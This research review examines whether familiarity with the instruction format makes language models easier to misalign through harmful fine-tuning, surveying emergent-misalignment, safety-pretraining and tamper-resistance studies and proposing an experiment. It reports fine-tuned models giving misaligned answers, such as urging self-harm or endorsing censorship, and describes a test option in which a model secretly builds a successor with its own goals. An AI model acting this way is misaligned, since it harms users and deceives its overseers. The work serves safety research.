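Betley and colleagues compared a base model with its instruction-trained version to test whether emergent misalignment depends on post-training. One popular idea was that a model must first learn in detail how good and bad assistants behave before narrow harmful training can make it behave like a bad one. If so, a base model should be much less affected.

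They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model specialised in programming, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. As controls, they trained other copies on secure code. They repeated the training to get five base models and six instruction-trained ones.

The fine-tuned base models answered the eight standard questions with code, so the researchers wrote each question into an unfinished web application that used Flask, a Python library. The model could then answer by writing text for the application to display.

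In the Flask test, base models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate. They did so far more often than base models trained on secure code, and more often than the instruction-trained models. Betley and colleagues published the rates for each question as a bar chart without exact figures, and they advise caution about the absolute numbers.

One reason for caution is that misaligned answers are hard to distinguish from answers that only contain insecure code. A base model asked what it would do as ruler of the world might list harmless things but include a command that deletes files. The judge would rate the answer as misaligned, but the model may only be repeating what it learned from the coding data. To remove such cases, Betley and colleagues discarded base-model answers that scored below 95 out of 100 for coherence, compared with a cut-off of 50 for other models.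 They then checked by hand that most of the remaining misaligned answers contained something worse than insecure code.

The stricter cut-off made the evaluation slightly different for the two kinds of model. It removes both aligned and misaligned answers, so it could have raised or lowered the base models' rate. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that measured rates of emergent misalignment are sensitive to the questions, the judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. Across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

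A referee raised a more basic objection in the journal's peer review file, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, arguing that the Flask test was too close to the training data to support a claim of emergent misalignment. The referee also asked for tests on more base models. Betley and colleagues agreed that the formats were similar, but replied that many of the answers, such as telling a bored user to hurt themselves, had nothing to do with insecure code. Those answers are good evidence that the base models became broadly misaligned, but weaker evidence that base models are more susceptible than instruction-trained ones, because a close match between training and test formats could affect the two kinds of model differently.

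The result also comes from a single pair of models. Repeating the training reduces the effect of chance but cannot show whether other pairs would behave the same way. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, insecure code consistently misaligned only a few of the models, so the choice of pair could matter a lot. The pair is also a poor test of familiarity because Qwen base models already see instruction text in pretraining, and this one specialises in code, the format used for both training and testing.

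These results measure a different kind of harm from TamperBench's. Models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests but gave disturbing answers to innocent ones. Models that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment. A base model could therefore be more prone than its instruction-trained version to one kind of harm and less prone to the other.

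### Speed and the role of safety training

Betley and colleagues also provide a little evidence about how quickly models change. In the instruction-trained model, the probabilities given to misaligned answers began to differ between the insecure-code and secure-code versions after about 40 training steps. Owain Evans said in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the gap appeared even earlier in base models, though he did not know how robust this was. If the result is robust, it is evidence against the simplest prediction of the familiarity hypothesis, that the model with more instruction training should change sooner. But the base models also had no safety training for the fine-tuning to overcome, and Evans suggested that base models generally follow their fine-tuning data more closely.

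Instruction-trained models do not seem to simply return to their base behaviour after narrow harmful fine-tuning, which would make the two kinds of model more alike. Zhang and colleagues compared instruction-trained models after such fine-tuning with the original pretrained model. Harmlessness scores differed significantly in all seven comparisons on 320 harmful prompts and in three of five on 1,414 ordinary questions. A comparison with base models given the same harmful fine-tuning would show more directly whether the two kinds converge.

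"Helpful-only" models have learned to follow instructions but have had no safety training, so they can help separate the effects of refusal training from those of practice with the format. In their reply to the referee, Betley and colleagues pointed to experiments by OpenAI researchers in which training on narrow bad advice misaligned a helpful-only GPT-4o about as much as the safety-trained version. With o3-mini, a reasoning model, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one. Both versions of each model had learned to answer requests, so the difference in o3-mini probably has more to do with safety training than with familiarity with the format.

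## Whether changing pretraining data changes susceptibility

Comparisons of released models cannot isolate the effect of familiarity with instructions, because the models differ in too many other ways. Researchers who pretrain their own models could test the familiarity hypothesis directly by giving several models the same information in pretraining, varying only the share of it written as requests and responses, and then fine-tuning every model on the same harmful data.

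A literature search found no study that varies the amount of instruction-format text in pretraining and then fine-tunes the models on harmful data, though one may exist. *FineInstructions* pretrains models on either web documents or instruction pairs made from them. Those models would suit the first half of the experiment, but the paper does not fine-tune them on harmful data. The remaining evidence is indirect because it comes from studies that changed something else in pretraining: what the text said about AI, how many refusals it contained, whether it included safety judgements, or which facts it left out. Of these changes, only adding refusals also changed the amount of instruction-format text, and it changed the content too, so it does not isolate the effect of format.

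Askin and colleagues did find an effect of pretraining in their artificial language. They kept the layout constant and varied the share of pretraining answers that they had labelled misaligned. For the hardest task, raising that share increased misalignment in other subjects from 20% to 37% of the rate in the fine-tuned subject. The misalignment rate in other subjects roughly doubled, which implies that the rate in the fine-tuned subject rose only from about 35% to 41%. Pretraining therefore had a modest effect on how well the model learned the fine-tuning data and a much larger effect on how far misalignment spread to other subjects.

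### Text about AI systems

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied what the pretraining text said about AI to test whether models come to behave like the AI systems in their training data. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most documents that mention AI, about 9% of the total. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, making up about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems chose badly in the documents for the third model and well in those for the fourth.

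The main test described a scenario and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as designing a successor that would secretly keep the model's own goals. The researchers wrote synthetic documents to go with some of the questions and held the rest back. These are the shares of misaligned choices before any post-training:

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
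|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and a set of preference data, but much of the gap remained. When told in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI.

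The gap did not reliably protect the models from harmful fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and each dataset made all four broadly misaligned. Misalignment rates, published only as a graph, varied between models, but no kind of pretraining was consistently better. After training on financial advice, even the model whose pretraining data depicted well-behaved AI recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

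Harmless fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises left each model's misalignment rate close to its level after post-training. Even this much further training evidently did not erase what the models had learned in pretraining. But the test was fairly gentle, because the models had already trained on those multiple-choice questions in midtraining and had little left to learn from them.

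The results of fine-tuning on harmful answers bear on the earlier argument about characters. The model whose pretraining made good behaviour most likely should have ended up worst if training on unlikely answers pushes a model towards a different character, or best if good behaviour learned in pretraining protects it. Neither happened consistently, but the answer could depend on whether the models are compared by where they finished or by how much they changed. If they finished at similar levels on the scenario questions, the one that started lowest had risen the most. The researchers did not report how quickly each model changed.

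The design kept familiarity with the instruction format roughly equal across the four models, so none of the above concerns that familiarity. All four practised on multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that they would know the test format, and then trained on the same conversations.

### Refusals in conversation form

SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, comes closer to a test of format. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), its developers rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. SafeLM's pretraining therefore included extra request-and-response text, but the responses were refusals.

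In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SafeLM with SmolLM2, which has the same architecture but ordinary pretraining. They gave both models the same safety post-training, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K mathematics problems, some of which they had replaced with an equal number of harmful questions and answers. They also tested a third model, made by distilling SafeLM into SmolLM2. SmolLM2 generated its own responses to prompts from SafeLM's safety data and was trained to bring its prediction for each token closer to SafeLM's.

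After fine-tuning on mathematics alone, with no harmful examples, SmolLM2 had an attack success rate of 38.4% and the distilled model 21.4%. When 10% of the examples were harmful, the rates were 57.4% and 51.0%, and from 20% upwards the two models were about equally harmful. SafeLM's rate was much lower, at 23.2% when 20% of the examples were harmful. When 40% were harmful, its rate was 40.8%, roughly the same as SmolLM2's after fine-tuning on mathematics alone.

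At face value, this counts against the strong form of the familiarity hypothesis, since the model with more conversations in its safety data was less susceptible. But those conversations taught it to refuse as well as to take turns, and practice at refusing could easily outweigh any added risk from knowing the format. Sam and colleagues had the same problem when they introduced the safety data at different points in pretraining. Models given the data from the start, or from a fifth of the way through, remained relatively safe after fine-tuning on GSM8K. But models that started earlier had seen more conversations and more refusals, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. The study also did not use harmful fine-tuning data.

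SafeLM is also a much weaker model than SmolLM2, and a weak model may write fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful. After the same post-training, SafeLM scored 26.6% on MMLU, close to guessing, and 5.3% on GSM8K, while SmolLM2 scored 49.6% and 31.8%. Shang and colleagues attribute this gap to safety pretraining, but in experiments by Sam and colleagues, the safety data did not make the model worse at mathematics. Among models of SafeLM's size that they pretrained on 600 billion tokens, one with the safety data throughout scored 7.4% on GSM8K, and one with only safe web text scored 4.9%. SafeLM and SmolLM2 therefore probably differ in some other aspect of their pretraining, which could also affect how they respond to harmful fine-tuning.

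The distilled model makes a fairer comparison, because its average on ordinary tests was almost the same as SmolLM2's (48.2% against 48.0%). Its advantage shrank from 17 points with no harmful data to about 6 points with 10% harmful data, and then disappeared. Shang and colleagues conclude that some of SafeLM's robustness was lost in the transfer. SafeLM may also have owed part of its own advantage to being less capable.

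### Safety judgements between sentences

In another test, SafeLM barely resisted harmful fine-tuning. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned it on harmful instructions with harmful answers, and the success rate of attacks on it rose above 75%.

The two tests differed greatly in their training data and scoring. In the mixtures for which Shang and colleagues report SafeLM's rate, most examples were mathematics problems. Li and colleagues used almost entirely harmful data and made several passes over it. They also instructed their judge model to count vague or partial answers, and even an expression of willingness to help, as successes. SafeLM may well resist fine-tuning on data that is mostly harmless but not on data that is mostly harmful.

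Li and colleagues tested their own method, which adds safety verdicts to the pretraining text without removing or rewriting any of it. They cut each web document into segments of up to about 100 words and had a small classifier judge each one. After each segment they inserted its verdict, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, between two tags. They also placed the end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict, so that a model that had learned to judge its own output this way would stop there.

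They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text with these reflections, then gave it instruction training with similar reflections in the answers. A comparison model had the same training without the reflections. Before fine-tuning, both models and SafeLM refused almost all plain harmful requests. After harmful fine-tuning, the researchers tested all three on the direct harmful requests from Lyu and colleagues' study of templates. The comparison model and SafeLM each complied with more than 75% of the requests, while the model with reflections complied with 7%.

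That figure was low partly because the researchers mixed about 30 examples from each model's original instruction-training data into its fine-tuning data. For the model with reflections, these examples contained verdicts, so fine-tuning kept reinforcing the habit of giving them. The other models had no such habit to reinforce.

The researchers also changed the chat template for the model with reflections, and only for that model. They fine-tuned it with an ordinary template, then at test time added the tag that opens a verdict, which prompted the model to judge the request before answering. When they removed both aids, its attack success rate rose sharply:

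| Fine-tuning data | With both aids | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless (GSM8K) | 0.00% | 20.75% |
| Harmful | 7.00% | 79.50% |

At 79.5%, the model was about as harmful as those without reflections. The researchers removed both aids together, so we don't know how much each contributed. The changed template makes the comparison with the other models particularly hard to interpret, since a mismatch between fine-tuning and test formats can preserve refusals by itself. Changing the other models' templates as well, for example by adding the opening words of a refusal, would have made the comparison fairer.

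Li and colleagues designed the method for companies that sell fine-tuning through an online service. Such a company can add examples to a customer's data and controls the template, so it can realistically use both aids. Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave the aids out, and the researchers acknowledge that the method does not protect open models.

Better evidence that pretraining matters comes from comparing a model that had reflections only in its instruction training with one that had them in both pretraining and instruction training. The two held up about equally well under harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the model with reflections only in instruction training soon stopped producing them, while the other continued for longer. If both models had the same aids, which seems likely, the changed template cannot explain the difference.

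Learning a behaviour early may therefore make it harder to remove. This complicates the familiarity hypothesis, because the request-and-response text in pretraining usually shows an assistant behaving well. A model pretrained on more of this text might learn new answers faster but keep its old ones longer.

Practice in one format did not carry over to another without help. In a test that forced the model to start its answer with the opening of a harmful one, the researchers compared all four combinations:

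| Reflections in pretraining | Reflections in instruction training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% |

Pretraining on 100 billion tokens of documents with reflections did not by itself visibly change how the model behaved in conversation. The documents helped only after instruction training had put reflections inside answers. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between pretraining documents and instruction data. They did not test a fine-tuning attack, but their result suggests that a change in plain pretraining text may not show up in a chat test.

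### Knowledge the model never had

The strongest resistance to harmful fine-tuning came from removing knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce open models with little knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons. They searched the pretraining data for relevant documents using a list of key terms and, in one version, a small classifier that checked the documents the list had flagged. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed 8.4% of the documents. They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge.

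The filtered models, which had 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about the subject. This was more than ten times what models with post-training safeguards could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Tice and colleagues had removed a similar share of documents, and their baseline started from one of the *Deep Ignorance* models, yet their filtered model became misaligned like the others. The results probably differ because the two kinds of harm require different things. A model can give reckless financial advice without knowing rare facts. It needs only a tendency to recommend bad ideas, which a narrow dataset can teach quickly. Answering specialised biology questions requires many facts, which a model doesn't learn just by becoming willing to answer.

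Missing facts take much longer to replace than a missing format because every fine-tuning example repeats the format but covers only a small part of the facts. Suppose a subject consists of 10,000 separate facts, and a model is fine-tuned on 1,000 question-and-answer examples that each teach one fact. All 1,000 examples train the model on the format, but they cover at most a tenth of the facts. Real facts are not so separate, and a model can infer some from others, but every example still has the same format.

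O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so the models could evidently still read a question and answer it from the text provided. They had no formal instruction training, so the experiment did not test whether refusals could be weakened. A model like this could comply with every harmful request on the filtered subject and still get a low StrongREJECT score.

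The effect of fine-tuning also depends on whether later training suppressed a model's knowledge or the model never had it. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on GSM8K, which contains only mathematics problems, and its accuracy on a version of WMDP-Bio hardly changed (24.6% to 25.2%). After the same fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.3% in a model that had learned the biology and then been trained with a method meant to remove it. Refusal training is more like suppression, because the model can usually still produce the harmful answer and fine-tuning only has to undo the refusals.

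Filtering works less well when a model can infer what the filter removed. Li and colleagues showed this using invented drugs and effects, where the only harmful requests were questions about what would cause a given bad effect. They removed all pretraining text that directly answered such questions but kept text listing drugs' side effects. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model still answered 43.2% of the harmful requests, presumably by reversing what it knew about side effects. Removing every mention of a bad effect brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

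Familiarity with instructions would be hard to filter out for a similar reason, since ordinary web text also teaches it. The Response Tuning experiments suggest it would also be easy to restore. The resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* therefore gives little reason to expect that leaving instruction data out of pretraining would delay harmful learning for long.

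## An experiment that would isolate format familiarity

A research group that pretrains its own models can decide how familiar each one is with an instruction format before any harmful fine-tuning begins. If it also varies the fine-tuning format and the test format separately, the three explanations predict different results. The design has four factors with two options each:

| Factor | First option | Second option |
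|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Documents | Requests and responses made from the same documents |
| Refusal training | None | The same examples for every model |
| Fine-tuning format | The instruction format used in pretraining | A newly invented format |
| Test format | The instruction format | The invented format |

The first three factors produce eight kinds of fine-tuned model. Testing each kind in both formats gives 16 curves to compare.

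### Building the models

*FineInstructions* has shown that the pretraining part is feasible. At least 80% of each answer in its pairs is copied from the source document, but the two training sets still differ in content. A judge model discarded weak pairs, and the pairs left out headers, footers and other low-value text that the documents-only models had to learn to predict. A stricter version could pretrain the document group on the answers alone, joined into plain passages. Both groups would then see nearly the same facts in the same words, though the researchers would have to match either the number of tokens or the number of passages.

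Refusal training is harder to arrange. The researchers would have to do it themselves with an existing safety dataset, as Hsiung and colleagues did. Refusal examples in the instruction format would teach that format to the document group and might also make refusals depend on it. One solution is to teach refusals in a third format, such as letters and replies, and check that they transfer equally well to both formats under study.

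The harmful fine-tuning data would be a fixed research set with restricted access. Every model would train on the same requests and responses in the same order, with only the layout changed. The test requests would come from a separate set.

The experiment needs a different harmful behaviour for models without refusal training, because they may answer most harmful requests before fine-tuning starts. For these models, the fixed set could pair ordinary questions with bad advice, which few models give by default.

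### Measuring the whole curve

Most tests of tampering compare a model before and after the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, object that this treats a model that stays safe for 400 steps the same as one that fails at step 50, if both end in the same state. They test the model at intervals during fine-tuning and combine two scores at each step t:

tamper resistance score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

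Safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test used in *Deep Ignorance*, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral adds up the scores over a run of T steps:

tamper resistance integral = ∫₀ᵀ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

The published values for 11 models lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so the researchers evidently divided the integral by T to get an average. In an invented example, capability stays at 0.6 while safety drops suddenly from 0.9 to 0.2. Over 500 steps, the product of the two averages 0.46 if the drop comes at step 400 and 0.16 if it comes at step 50.

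Multiplying the scores prevents a broken model from looking safe. The Llama model defended with TAR had an average safety of 0.917, which means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly. Random guessing would get about 25%, so it was probably failing to give valid answers. Its average capability was 0.144, and it came last.

A study of familiarity would need to replace the biology test with a measure of refusals and test much more often. Dahlgren and Muhamed tested every 100 steps, which is too coarse to detect a difference of 50 steps. Format learning can be even faster. In *WildSci* (2026), a model training on multiple-choice science questions gave a readable final answer 88.86% of the time by step 5 and about 95% by step 20, while its accuracy kept improving afterwards. Testing every five steps, as in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, would show whether a model familiar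 with the format gains only during that early period.

The number of steps until harmfulness passes a chosen threshold is a simpler summary than the integral. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) uses this number to define a weak form of resistance. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recover temporarily during an attack, so a crossing should count only if harmfulness stays above the threshold for several tests in a row.

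### An invented example

Suppose the threshold is answering half of the harmful test requests, and all the models have had the same refusal training. Each model takes its test in the format used for its fine-tuning. These invented figures are the steps needed to reach the threshold:

| Pretraining text | Instruction format | Novel format |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 120 | 130 |
| Instruction pairs | 60 | 125 |
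| Steps saved by instruction pretraining | 60 | 5 |

Instruction pretraining saves 60 steps in the instruction format, but some of that may have nothing to do with the format. The pairs might have taught the model more facts or made it quicker to learn in general, and either advantage should also help in the novel format, where the saving is only 5 steps. Subtracting one saving from the other leaves the part specific to the format:

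format-specific speed-up = (120 − 60) − (130 − 125) = 55 steps

This calculation, called a difference in differences, also removes any difficulty that the novel format poses equally for both groups. If practice with one instruction format makes a model better at all of them, part of the benefit of familiarity appears in the novel column and is subtracted too. The 55 steps measure familiarity with a particular layout, not with requests and responses in general.

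The researchers should also report ratios. Instruction pretraining makes the model twice as fast in the instruction format and 1.04 times as fast in the novel one, so the format-specific factor is about 1.9. A higher learning rate might halve every number in the table, which would cut the difference to 27.5 steps but leave the ratio unchanged.

### A harmless task for comparison

The same models should also learn something harmless, such as answering in rhyme, from the same number of examples of about the same length. Suppose that in the instruction format the document model needs 100 steps to rhyme in half of its answers, and the instruction-pretrained model needs 50. Familiarity has then halved the training time for both the harmful and the harmless task, so it speeds up learning in general. If both models needed 100 steps to learn to rhyme, familiarity would seem to help specifically with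 learning harmful behaviour or with undoing refusals.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* includes a similar measure, trainability, which compares how many steps a defended model and an undefended model need to learn a harmless task. The paper uses it to check that a defence has not made the model useless for ordinary customers.

Rhyming is an imperfect comparison because no earlier training discourages it, whereas harmful fine-tuning has to overcome refusals. The researchers could add a harmless task that also has to overcome refusals, for example by training every model to decline questions about gardening and then fine-tuning it to answer them. If familiarity halved the fine-tuning time for gardening questions and harmful requests but not for rhymes, familiarity would be making trained refusals easier to remove, whether or not the subject was harmful.

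### Starting levels and answer quality

A model that already answers many harmful requests before fine-tuning starts closer to the 50% mark. Suppose the instruction-pretrained model in the example started at 30% and the document model at 5%, and the document model passed 30% at step 70. If the document model then needed 50 more steps to reach 50%, compared with the instruction-pretrained model's 60, the difference in starting rates would explain the whole apparent speed-up. Ideally, both models would start at the same rate. Otherwise, the researchers can count steps from the point where each model reaches the same rate.

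Comparing the total change doesn't solve the problem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that were better aligned before training on insecure code tended to deteriorate more (a correlation of −0.60), even after controlling for model size. The paper cautions that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

Refusals and answer quality need separate scores. When Fraser and colleagues asked a fine-tuned Llama model for insults to use at a family dinner, it produced a harmless sentence about the economy, and their judge counted this as fulfilling the request. Quality scores could also favour one group, since *FineInstructions* reports that pretraining on its pairs produces a model that consistently gives long answers. A judge that rewards detail might rate such a model as more harmful even if it refused as often as the others.

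### Repeated runs

The experiment changes the pretraining text, so the researchers have to repeat the pretraining. Fine-tuning a single pair of models 20 times would measure that pair precisely but could not show whether the gap came from the text or from chance differences between the two pretraining runs. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained 45 new versions of the small Pythia models with different random seeds. Training was mostly consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers.

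Three seeds may be enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studied the effect of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. In 3-billion-parameter models, the gain on a set of standard tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points for all three seeds. On a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

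The fine-tuning also needs to be repeated. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two published defences and found that changing only the random order of the training data could make a defence appear to hold or fail. The test format also affected the scores. One defended model scored close to chance on a test of hazardous knowledge in the standard format, but above 45% when the researchers added a chat template and read its full answers.

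Learning rates should range from one too low to teach anything to one high enough to damage the model, as *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* recommends. At the top of that range, every model may cross the threshold almost immediately, which would hide any effect of familiarity. All the models should have the same settings, whereas in TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings for each model.

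Three pretraining runs for each kind of text, each with and without refusal training, would produce 12 models to fine-tune. Fine-tuning each model in two formats, on harmful and harmless data, with three learning rates and three seeds, would take 432 runs. That is a lot, but the models could be as small as those in *FineInstructions*.

### Proving that the novel format is unfamiliar

The researchers would invent the novel format and search the pretraining data for anything like it. They would build the format from ordinary words because control tokens can cause problems. They would then check the models' prediction loss and answering rate in both formats, before and after refusal training. The two groups of models should differ clearly in the instruction format and hardly at all in the novel one.

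A third group, pretrained on the same question-and-answer pairs as the instruction-pretrained group but in the novel format, would make the test much stronger because the two groups would differ only in layout. If familiarity with a layout speeds up harmful learning, each group should learn faster in its own format. Otherwise, the speed-up in the main comparison probably came from something else in the pairs.

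### Results that would support each explanation

The next table gives invented step counts for models fine-tuned in the instruction format, supposing that only one explanation were true:

| Pretraining text and test format | Only familiarity matters | Only format match matters | Only content and settings matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, instruction format | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Instruction pairs, instruction format | 60 | 120 | 120 |
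| Documents, novel format | 120 | 200 | 120 |
| Instruction pairs, novel format | 60 | 200 | 120 |

An effect of familiarity would appear as a difference between the two kinds of pretraining, and an effect of format match as a difference between the two test formats. If match matters, models should become harmful sooner when tested in the format they were fine-tuned in, including when that format is the novel one. If neither difference is large, but changing the responses or the learning rate shifts all the counts, the result favours content and settings as the explanation. A real experiment could easily find a mixture of all three.

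The strong form of the familiarity hypothesis needs further evidence, because the step counts only measure speed. The researchers would have to continue fine-tuning until harmfulness levelled off, and the instruction-pretrained models would have to end up more harmful in the instruction format, with no similar gap in the novel one. They could also compare models at the same loss on the harmful responses, since Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment largely follows that loss. If the model familiar with the format reached each loss sooner but was no more harmful at that loss, familiarity would only be speeding up learning.

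Finding no difference between the pretraining groups would be harder to interpret, because the document group might have become nearly as familiar with the format from ordinary web text. The loss and answering-rate checks would show whether that had happened. If the groups differed clearly in familiarity but still became harmful at the same speed, that would count against even the weak form of the hypothesis, at least for models of that size.
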